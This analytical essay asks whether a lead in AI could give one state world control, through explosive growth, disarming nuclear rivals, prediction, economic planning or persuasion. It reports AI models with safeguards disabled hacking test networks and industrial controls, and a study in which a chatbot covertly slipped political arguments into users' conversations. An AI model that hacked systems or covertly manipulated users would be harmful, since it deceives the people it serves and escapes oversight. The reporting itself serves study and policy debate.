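Newer models have not settled the question. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti's finding that automation causes explosive growth only if it removes every weak link in production. It suggests that the last weak link will be people checking AI's work. But according to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and colleagues now have a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

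The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that explosive-growth models depend too heavily on one number. Slightly higher returns to adding machines and AI workers can make output race to infinity in these models, instead of growth eventually settling down. The article questions whether returns would stay high, citing a finding that American research productivity halves every 13 years. It also argues that production needs consumers. This argument applies less to a government determined to dominate, which could keep using its output to build more factories and robots regardless of what its citizens wanted to buy.

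### The AI economy in late 2026

AI companies are still very small compared with the world economy. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October. OpenAI's was running at $50 billion a year at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier (Landymore, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, 2026). Together that is about 0.1 per cent of world output, which is roughly $130 trillion a year. Their combined revenue would have to double nine times to equal half of world output.

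Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times the figure for a year earlier. If revenue kept growing at that rate, it would exceed world output in less than three years, so growth will have to slow, as OpenAI's already has.

Americans are spending about $840 billion a year on data centres and the equipment inside them, about 2.5 per cent of the country's output. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates that this building boom has raised output by only about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. He used the Federal Reserve's economic model and assumed that three-quarters of the extra investment went on imports, which do not add to American output.

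Furman left out productivity gains from using AI, which he calls "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues reach a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), though they think large effects are likely later.

The International Monetary Fund expects the United States economy to grow by 2.3 per cent in 2026, more slowly than the world economy, which it expects to grow by 3.1 per cent (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). These figures are little help in predicting what would happen if robots could build more robots. But they show that the country with most of the best AI companies produces far less than half of world output and relies on imported equipment to run those companies' models.

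### From output to control

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that even if Davidson were right about growth, a much larger economy would not give a country control over nuclear-armed rivals. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States cannot dictate to either because both could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. Before such weapons existed, a country with a much larger economy could eventually build a much larger army and win.

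Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this, but replied that such a large economic lead would also bring a lead in technology, which would probably let the leader destroy a rival's ability to retaliate. The leader would therefore still need a military advantage to turn its wealth into control over a nuclear power.

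## From an AI lead to military dominance

Davidson's reply to Winter-Levy assumes that a big technological lead would let its owner destroy a nuclear rival's ability to retaliate. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets two conditions for such a "decisive military advantage". AI would have to improve military capability very suddenly, because other states could match a gradual improvement or interfere before it was complete. It would also have to break nuclear deterrence. Katzke and Futerman take the assumption that superintelligence would meet these conditions from people who want the United States to race for it. They examine what follows from the assumption but don't argue that it is true.

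### What a second strike prevents

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act because acting would bring it too much harm or too uncertain a result. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, say that nuclear deterrence rests mainly on second-strike capability, the ability to suffer a nuclear attack and still hit back with devastating force. States protect their missiles by keeping them in hardened silos, on moving trucks or in submarines.

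A second-strike capability does not protect a state from every threat. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons when it collapsed in 1991. A leader in AI might get much of what it wanted through trade, bribery or persuasion, without disabling a rival's missiles. But if the rival's government refused to obey, the leader could not compel it without risking nuclear retaliation against its own cities.

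Pimpale lists the ways retaliation can fail. The victim's leaders may be dead or unwilling to give the order. Its weapons may not survive. Or they may not do damage the attacker cares about, because the attacker has missile defences, shelters, or a ruler indifferent to citizens' deaths. A decisive advantage has to cause at least one of these failures.

According to a RAND summary on ScienceBlog, states may seek the ability to strike first as bargaining leverage, even if they never intend to use it. A government that thought its missiles were exposed might give way in a crisis, but it might also build more missiles or prepare to fire them sooner.

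### How complete a first strike must be

A counterforce strike is an attack on an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. Suppose the enemy has N separately protected weapons. The attacker destroys each one before launch with probability p, and its missile defences stop each survivor with probability d. If these chances are independent of one another, then:

P(nothing gets through) = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)]^N

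| Enemy weapons | 99% destroyed before launch, no missile defence | 99% destroyed before launch, defences stop 90% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

These percentages are invented, but they show why even an excellent first strike is not good enough, and that combining methods helps a great deal. A missile defence that would fail against a full attack becomes valuable when only one or two missiles are left. Even with the methods combined, an attacker facing 100 weapons would have a one in ten chance of being hit. Katzke and Futerman think the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major city to do so.

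The weakest assumption here is that each weapon survives or fails independently of the others. A single submarine that the attacker fails to find can carry dozens of warheads, and if the attacker is wrong about how the enemy hides its trucks, all of them could survive. But a flaw in software that many missiles share could disable them together.

### Finding hidden weapons

For most of the nuclear age, the superpowers' arsenals seemed too large, scattered and well hidden for anyone to destroy in one attack. Lieber and Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that computers have been changing this. More accurate missiles can destroy hardened silos, and better sensors make weapons harder to hide. Their argument is more worrying because it does not depend on superintelligence.

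AI could help locate mobile missile launchers, which China, Russia and North Korea all use, by combining satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) drew on RAND workshops with experts in nuclear security and AI. According to Government Executive (2018), the report warned that even a modest improvement in tracking enemy missiles could make a state feel much less secure and destabilise a crisis.

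However, AI can only analyse what sensors record. Light and radio waves do not travel far through seawater, so navies mainly listen for submarines, and a quiet one in a large ocean is hard to hear. An attacker might need sensors across whole oceans, and installing them would require ships and take years. It would also need to locate every launcher and submarine at the same moment and have a weapon close enough to hit each one before it moved.

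The hiding side can also use AI to plan unpredictable routes and place convincing decoys. *AI and ISR* describes critics who point out that hiders have usually adapted faster than hunters expected.

Still, better algorithms might get much more out of existing sensors. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory by Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), lists detecting undersea vehicles among the problems where researchers can easily check whether an idea works. AI agents could try thousands of ideas on such a problem, and only one has to succeed. Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but they warned that a country that made one would keep it secret.

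### Missile defences and drones

A missile defence has to hit very fast objects and tell real warheads from decoys. An attacker can respond by adding warheads and decoys, often for less than the defender spends on interceptors. President Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against Soviet missiles in 1983, but the United States has never built one that could stop a large attack.

Pimpale argues in AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research might make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. A country with a lead in AI could then build sensors, interceptors and precise weapons on a scale that nobody can afford today, while a country with weaker AI struggled to build countermeasures. The argument holds only if the gap in AI is large, because if both countries' costs fell tenfold, the enemy could also afford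 many more missiles and decoys.

Large numbers of autonomous drones might help find launchers or destroy them on the ground. Ukraine gave a small demonstration in June 2025, when it used 117 drones smuggled into Russia on trucks to attack several long-range bomber bases. The operation took about eighteen months to prepare and damaged aircraft parked in the open, but it did not hit Russia's missile silos or submarines. An attacker trying to disarm Russia would have to get drones near hundreds of targets, many of them mobile or underwater, and if Russia discovered even a few of the drones, that could start the war the attacker was trying to avoid.

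China is already adapting to the threat of a disarming attack, even without a superintelligent adversary. The Arms Control Association reports that China is improving its early warning, its command systems and its missiles' ability to survive an attack and get past defences. The Pentagon thinks China is also moving towards being able to launch its missiles after detecting an attack but before the first warhead lands. In December 2024, China tested several long-range missiles in quick succession. A state that launches on warning doesn't need its silos to survive, so an attacker would have to destroy them almost without notice. However, launching on warning also means that a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

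### Attacks on command systems

Retaliation also requires someone to give the order and a way to get it to the crews. An attack on the enemy's leaders and communications, known as a decapitation strike, could therefore prevent retaliation. AI might contribute by hacking into military networks, and AI models have recently become much better at hacking.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this skill on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had completed its hardest range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and did not deliberately leave a way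 in.

The models began with network access but no account, and had to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows computers without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

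*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest account of the conditions. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Automated security software was running, but no person or AI was responding to alarms. One standard Windows protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software patches dated from before September. The network was small and had no real users. A misconfigured router also let the models pose as machines inside the network, which gave them more initial access than AISI had intended. But AISI thinks that bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results.

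Some tests have gone beyond office computers to industrial equipment. In an isolated laboratory run by the consulting firm Booz Allen, AI models met every objective in eight such scenarios. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that they went from a breach at the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes, and that they moved physical machinery.

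Disarming a state would be far harder than either test. The attacker would have to enter many different networks, some custom-built and with no internet connection, and stay hidden in all of them until the chosen moment. It could not practise on the real systems, and every part of the attack would have to work the first time. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are statistically consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 22 per cent. The table above shows that even a 1 per cent failure rate is too high against a large arsenal.

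Some precautions also cannot be hacked. Each British prime minister writes letters by hand telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has wiped out the government, and the letters stay in safes on the submarines.

Hacking is also a poor way to threaten a rival. Pimpale distinguishes capabilities that still work after their owner reveals them, such as nuclear weapons, from those that depend on secrecy. If a government proves it can shut down a rival's missiles, the rival will look for the flaw and fix it. So a state that relies on hacking may have to attack without warning, and cannot use hacking for years of quiet coercion.

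Governments already combine hacking with conventional force. The United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities and against Venezuela in January 2026, according to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Neither country could have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

### Defenders have AI too

A rival can use AI to find and repair flaws in its own networks before anyone attacks. This is already happening in civilian software. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that AI lets people find and fix vulnerabilities "faster than ever". Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand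 vulnerabilities in a month. Open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones, so even a state without a leading AI company can search for flaws with a fairly recent model.

Defenders, though, cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, according to the NCSC's Dave Chismon, whose view Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Chismon cited a maxim that the attacker's problems are technical while the defender's are political. An attacker loses little if its AI agent crashes someone else's computer, but a hospital cannot let an agent experiment on the machines that keep patients alive.

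In September, software was being patched at a record rate, but AI had not yet caused a matching rise in attacks. By late November the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, none of which used new kinds of weakness (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This rise is a serious problem for companies that neglect basic security, but it is much weaker evidence about nuclear command systems, which have few users and which armed forces can keep off public networks. Those systems may, however, contain old software that is slow and risky to change.

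### Could a lead of months be enough?

Aschenbrenner expects a leader with superintelligence to overcome all these obstacles quickly. His widely read essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) argues that a lead of months could be decisive, and that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". His example is the 1991 war against Iraq, in which the American-led coalition had technology perhaps 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's and destroyed much of a large army while losing very few soldiers. If AI could compress decades of military research into a year or two, he argues, a short lead would have a similar effect. He thinks better sensors, swarms of tiny drones and improved missile defences might even neutralise an enemy's nuclear weapons.

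The war against Iraq is evidence for the first part of this argument but not for the second, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A six-month lead would equal 20 years of ordinary progress only if military technology advanced 40 times as fast as usual. That rate would have to include building the weapons, training people to use them and deploying them. AI might design a better interceptor in an afternoon, but factories would still have to produce thousands of them.

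Military hardware has so far been slow to build and modify. Generous and colleagues note that the United States formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and that even modest changes to a nuclear warhead usually take a decade. They fear that, at this pace, American deterrent forces could not adapt fast enough to an enemy using AI. The enemy would also need time to build, but it could choose whatever was quickest, while the defender has to protect forces it designed decades ago.

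*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons only delay the loss of power for a state without AI comparable to the leader's. The state can use that time to make its second strike more secure, but it will not move fast enough to keep its power. This seems plausible if the gap stays wide for many years, but much less plausible if the state is only a few months behind.

Generous and colleagues suggest preparing many different means of retaliation, including designs that the United States developed but never deployed, so that no single breakthrough could defeat them all. They admit that this could start an arms race. These preparations would also make a disarming attack harder to plan, since the attacker would have to counter weapons it might not know about.

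A country also needs institutions to turn technology into national power. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes argues that reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not automatically make a country dominant. AGI usually means AI that can match people at nearly all mental tasks. Stokes proposes five mechanisms by which the United States or China might gain or lose power and influence. A government might lose power, for example, if it alarmed its allies or fell out with the company that controlled its best AI. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, observes that the ability to build leading models, and much of the knowledge of what they can do, lies mainly in private companies. A military would therefore have to get such a model from one of these companies before using it to plan a first strike.

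### Why a rival might attack first

Even if superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, the leader would have to finish building it first. Katzke and Futerman argue that rivals who expected it to give the leader a decisive advantage would have good reason to attack before then, because afterward the leader could disarm them. If rivals could still deter the leader once it had superintelligence, its advantage would not be decisive.

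An all-out attack on the United States would be suicidal, but Katzke and Futerman think a rival might gamble on a limited one. It could hack or bomb data centres and chip factories, or perhaps even use a small nuclear weapon, in the hope that the United States would not want to escalate. The decision comes down to a comparison. Let q be the chance that the project will lead to domination if nobody interferes, s the chance that an attack would stop it, and r the chance that the attack would start a full nuclear war. If D is the harm of being dominated and W the harm of nuclear war, attacking looks better than waiting when:

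s · q · D > r · W

Suppose the rival's leaders consider domination half as bad as nuclear war, give an attack a 50 per cent chance of success and think the project has a 20 per cent chance of bringing domination. They should then attack only if the risk of nuclear war is below 5 per cent. If they become certain that domination is coming, they should accept a risk of up to 25 per cent. The leading side's boasts could push them in that direction. Katzke and Futerman point to Amodei's hope that democracies could turn "robust military superiority" into an "eternal 1991", which might alarm readers in Moscow or Beijing.

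They allow three exceptions: rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, might not know about the project, or might think they could win the race themselves. The first two are unlikely for a project that needs enormous data centres and whose supporters describe it in public. The third fits late 2026 fairly well, because Chinese models are only months behind American ones. If rivals are holding back because they think they can win, the danger of attack will grow as one country pulls ahead.

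History gives some reason to doubt that rivals would attack. American officials discussed striking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, but decided against it. The Soviet Union considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, but did not. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025, but none of the countries they attacked had nuclear weapons. Governments have been much more cautious about attacking a nuclear power, though none has faced a rival it thought would be able to disarm it within months.

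### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (Google's former chief executive) and Alexandr Wang (now Meta's AI chief) based a proposal for keeping the peace on this danger. They called it "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. Any state that sought sole control of superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so no state would try. Longterm Wiki's *MAIM (Mutually Assured AI Malfunction)* describes responses that escalate from espionage to physical strikes on data centres. Supporters say that MAIM describes the situation states are already in. Pimpale agrees that frontier AI development is currently quite vulnerable to hacking and bombing.

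Under nuclear deterrence, a state can retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM it has to act before its rival succeeds, so it must notice the threat in time. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that states cannot reliably tell when a rival has reached superintelligence. Satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot show what is running inside. Even METR, working with Anthropic's internal data, could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up, and a foreign intelligence service would usually have less information.

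Longterm Wiki lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy among the critics, who also worry about unclear red lines. A nuclear explosion is easy to recognise, but AI capability improves gradually, and the same data centre might be used to design medicines one week and to help build a successor AI the next. If states don't agree on what counts as a bid for dominance, one may cross a line unknowingly or deliberately stay just short of it.

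Sabotage also risks escalation. Governments often respond mildly to hacking, but they would probably treat a missile strike on a data centre as an act of war. Sabotage may be hard to trace, and Generous and colleagues warn that deterrence fails when a state cannot confidently tell who attacked it. A government whose AI project was wrecked might retaliate against the wrong country.

MAIM also assumes that the leading state stays vulnerable. If its AI is the best at hacking and finding flaws, it may be able to protect its own project while sabotaging everyone else's. The threat of sabotage would then widen its lead. Rivals would have lost their less dangerous options, and although they could still bomb its data centres, they would be risking a war over an uncertain threat.

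*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND report by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), recommends that the United States focus on resilience instead of trying to win the AI race or slow it down. This means developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons and to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes. A government that trusts its ability to ride out an attack has less reason to bomb anyone's data centres. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz argues that the more confident nuclear states are in their second strike, the less likely they are to build AI into their forces in ways that let a crisis escalate at machine speed. A leader in AI that tried to make its rivals' missiles useless might therefore prompt them to hand more of the launch decision to machines.

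## How far prediction, planning and persuasion give control

An actor that can't outgrow or disarm its rivals might still hope to outthink them. If it could predict their moves, run an economy better than any market and persuade people to cooperate, it might hardly need force. Stancliff relies on something like this when he assumes that whoever computes the most wins.

### Intelligence and power

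In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor questioned the assumption. They argue that the thing to measure is power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors of 10,000 years ago, but they can change the planet's climate because they have inherited knowledge and tools. A later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describes a long causal chain between better AI and any effect on society, since AI does good or harm only once somebody uses it.

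The popular definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals in many domains doesn't separate intelligence from power, because it makes the most powerful people the most intelligent. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, points out that Stalin would then be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin was certainly cunning, but his power also came from a party, an army and a secret police.

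According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI. That would rule out a takeover by AI systems, but one of those organisations could still come to control all the others. Intelligence and power are different things, but great intelligence might still bring power. Our ancestors became more powerful through tools rather than better brains, but they needed intelligence to invent those tools.

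In a set of slides on the essay, Narayanan sorts tasks by what limits human performance. In chess the limit is computation, so machines have far surpassed people. In medical research the limit is knowledge that nobody has yet, and even a brilliant researcher has to wait for trial results. Some tasks, such as writing, have inherent limits that skill can't remove. Narayanan thinks most tasks are not like chess. He and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because people are already close to the best possible performance.

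The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to assume they lie at the human level. In 1980, professional pundits would have looked like the best possible forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then found "superforecasters" who did better, and teams of them using simple software did better still. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting may be closer to its limit than most skills are.

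In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would have much of an advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, because the returns to intelligence diminish as plans get longer. Engineers can check a bridge design before anyone builds it, but a ten-year strategy depends on thousands of other people's choices, and nobody can judge it until its results are known.

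Barak and Edelman's evidence includes test scores of Swedish men. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average and chief executives of large companies about 0.85, though the executives earned three times as much. This is weak support, because medical schools, unlike company boards, select for exam results, and none of the men could think a thousand times faster than the others. A reader of the essay also objected that an AI would need only one long-range strategy that worked, so they have to show that no such strategy exists.

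They wrote when GPT-3 was still impressive and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) had achieved little outside games. The OpenAI model that took over the UK institute's test network in December 2026 worked for a median of about 15 hours. But an attacker can see within seconds how a computer network responds, whereas the results of most political plans take longer to appear.

The best reply to Barak and Edelman is that a small advantage, repeated many times, can put one side ahead without any grand strategy. Suppose one side wins 52 per cent of its contests with a rival and the results are independent. After 1,000 contests it has about an 89 per cent chance of being ahead, and after 10,000 it is almost certain to be. An actor with enough chips could run that many negotiations, trades or hacking attempts at once. An article from the publisher O'Reilly also says AI's danger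 lies in scale, and that it hardly matters whether AI does a given task better than a person.

Small edges add up like this only if the contests are numerous and independent. Thousands of copies of one model may all make the same mistake on the same day. The decisions that matter most to a would-be world ruler, such as whether to attack a nuclear power, come up only once, and a 52 per cent chance is then little better than a coin toss.

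### Prediction

Some systems are hard to predict however clever the forecaster is. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. If they double every two days, then:

error after t days = starting error × 2^(t/2)

If a forecast's error doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by 2 × log₂(1,000) days, or about 20. Measuring them a million times more precisely extends it by about 40 days. Extending it by a full year would require measurements roughly 10⁵⁵ times more precise.

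Weather may be even harder to predict than that. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies double much faster than errors in large storms, so each further improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less. AI has made forecasting faster and better within this limit. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute, but it could not predict storms months ahead. *The Power of Intelligence* makes the point more generally, questioning the common assumption that a mind with unlimited memory and computing power, but still bound by the laws of physics, would have practically unbounded power.

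It is uncertain how much of this applies to societies. Barak and Edelman call large social systems "chaotic", but a footnote says they don't mean this in the strict mathematical sense. Nobody has equations for a society, so nobody can calculate how fast errors in predicting it double. Some things are easy to predict, such as roughly how many 30-year-olds a country will have in 2050, because most of them have already been born. Others depend on accidents. In June 1914, Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver took a wrong turn and stopped near the man who then shot the archduke. A month later Europe was at war, though historians still argue about whether the war would have happened without the assassination.

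Unlike the weather, people also react to predictions. A forecast that a bank will fail can make it fail. Opponents who know that someone is predicting their moves can choose them by rolling dice, and then even a superintelligence could not predict those moves from past behavior.

I think the argument from chaos weakens the case for computational absolutism less than it first seems to, because control rarely needs long forecasts. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by measuring the temperature and correcting it, without predicting the weather. Similarly, a government that learned of every protest within minutes and responded at once would not have to foresee any of them. Faster computing helps a great deal with this kind of control, but the government would also need police who responded when sent, so it would already have to hold ordinary power. Chaos is therefore a much bigger problem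 for someone relying on a clever plan to gain power than for someone who already has it.

### Planning

Economists have argued for a century about whether a central authority could run an economy. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist state could not work out which of its options made the best use of resources. For example, a state building a railway across a mountain range might have to choose between a tunnel, which uses more steel, and a longer route, which uses more labour. In a market, the planner can compare the prices of steel and labour, which come from owners bidding against each other. If the state owns all the steel mills and machines, nobody bids, and there are no meaningful prices to compare.

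Friedrich Hayek and others objected that solving the equations needed to plan an economy was hopeless in practice. Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices itself. It would tell factory managers to produce as cheaply as possible at those prices, then raise the price of anything that ran short and lower the price of anything that piled up. In an essay published in 1967, Lange asked "so what's the trouble?" and proposed solving the equations on a computer.

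By then Hayek had moved to a stronger argument. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he said that the planner's main difficulty is getting the facts. A shipper knows which boats are sailing half empty this week, and a foreman knows which machine jams in damp weather. People don't write most of this down, and they couldn't put some of it into words. Prices let others benefit from it anyway. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and people around the world use less tin without knowing why the price rose. Hayek later added that some of the knowledge a planner needs does not exist yet. Even customers don't know whether they want a new product until a firm tries to sell it.

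More compute helps with the part of this problem that is calculation, though less than Lange expected. The statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated in 2012 that a desktop computer could solve a standard planning problem with about 12 million variables in minutes. But a realistic plan has to treat bread in Omsk on Tuesday as different from bread in Minsk on Friday, which might multiply the variables by a million. With the standard methods, the work grows roughly as the number of variables to the power 3.5:

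(10⁶)^3.5 = 10²¹ times as much work

A planner could settle for an approximate answer, as every real firm does, but could not learn from calculation alone that a machine has jammed.

Recent writers disagree about whether AI can acquire that knowledge. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig, in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), argue that it can turn much local know-how into data that a head office can own and process, which would favour larger and more centralised organisations. The AI Futures Project observes that people have hundreds of millions of conversations a day with ChatGPT, from which a good enough learning system might learn a lot about society. Those conversations may already include local knowledge like the shipper's.

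The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde doubts that machine learning can replace markets, partly because people change their behaviour once someone uses their data to decide what they get. Soviet factory managers, for example, routinely understated what they could produce so that planners in Moscow would set them easier targets. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that gaining new knowledge often means experimenting on people, and that societies limit how fast anyone may do so. An absolute ruler could ignore those limits, but would have to learn from people who were afraid and had good reason to lie.

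Even if Hayek was entirely right, a tyrant could leave the markets alone and tax them. Stalin's planning was enormously wasteful, yet he ruled until he died. Hayek's argument is a problem for a more ambitious version of the claim, that a data centre can replace everyone who knows how things work. Until it can, the ruler needs those people and has to give them a reason to help.

### Hard problems

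Computer scientists had another reason to think that some plans would remain too hard to compute. The 3-SAT problem is to determine whether a long list of conditions can all hold at once, where each condition involves three yes-or-no choices. Many scheduling and design problems can be rewritten in this form. With n choices there are 2ⁿ combinations. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, even the best method needs time that grows exponentially with n in the worst case.

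In October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis that its AI had found, along with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and its Claude model had found the core of it without human help. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the hypothesis or a stronger version, which is now also refuted, so those results are unsupported. Arguments that cited them as limits on what a superintelligence could compute need a different basis.

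But a method whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially can still be too slow to be useful. A method that took 2^√n steps for n choices would refute the hypothesis. (This is an invented example, not the running time of either company's method.) With 10,000 choices, it would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years.

The more famous question, P versus NP, remains open. It is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. "Quickly" here means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the answer were yes, and one actor secretly had a practical method, it could break most of the encryption that protects banks, governments and armies. That would give it real power, which is the best reason for anyone worried about computational absolutism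 to follow this branch of mathematics. The October result does not make this possible. Codebreakers have been able to factor large numbers in less than exponential time for decades, and users of encryption that depends on factoring have responded with longer keys.

Computational hardness was never much protection against a would-be ruler, because it concerns the worst cases, and existing software solves many practical problems with millions of choices. Even with a fast solver, someone must still work out which conditions to give it, which is Hayek's problem again. A lasting monopoly also looks less likely because two rival companies had refutations and, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

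### Persuasion

Barak and Edelman doubted that greater intelligence would help much with manipulating people, and compared it to trying to talk a dog out of a bone. Experiments now provide good evidence on how persuasive AI can be.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Some of the human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics themselves, had paid time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far opinions shifted compared with a chat about something non-political.

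| Persuader | Shift towards the persuader's side (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 |

None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments reliably beat the AI. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21p, compared with 7p for professional fundraisers. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is only very mildly against a person's interests, so this result does not settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models also outperformed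 standard campaign advertisements.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims changed people's views more. It made little difference whether the claims were true, and people were bad at telling which ones were false.

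Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The gain in donations had also disappeared about four and a half months later, when the researchers offered people a new chance to give.

These people had agreed to hear an argument in return for payment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people who had not agreed to it. They built a chatbot, had American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For one group, the chatbot worked arguments against the user's view of universal basic income into conversations over eight weeks, whenever there was a natural opening. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some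 of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. Support for a $1,500 monthly payment shifted by about 1 percentage point and 21 points respectively, and the 1-point shift can't be distinguished from zero. The chatbot found a chance to make its case in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations with the hidden-persuasion group, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered its arguments, even after the researchers added prompts to get people talking about the economy. The rarity of these chances doesn't fully explain the weak effect, because people who gave the chatbot more of them were no more persuaded. Users in this group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

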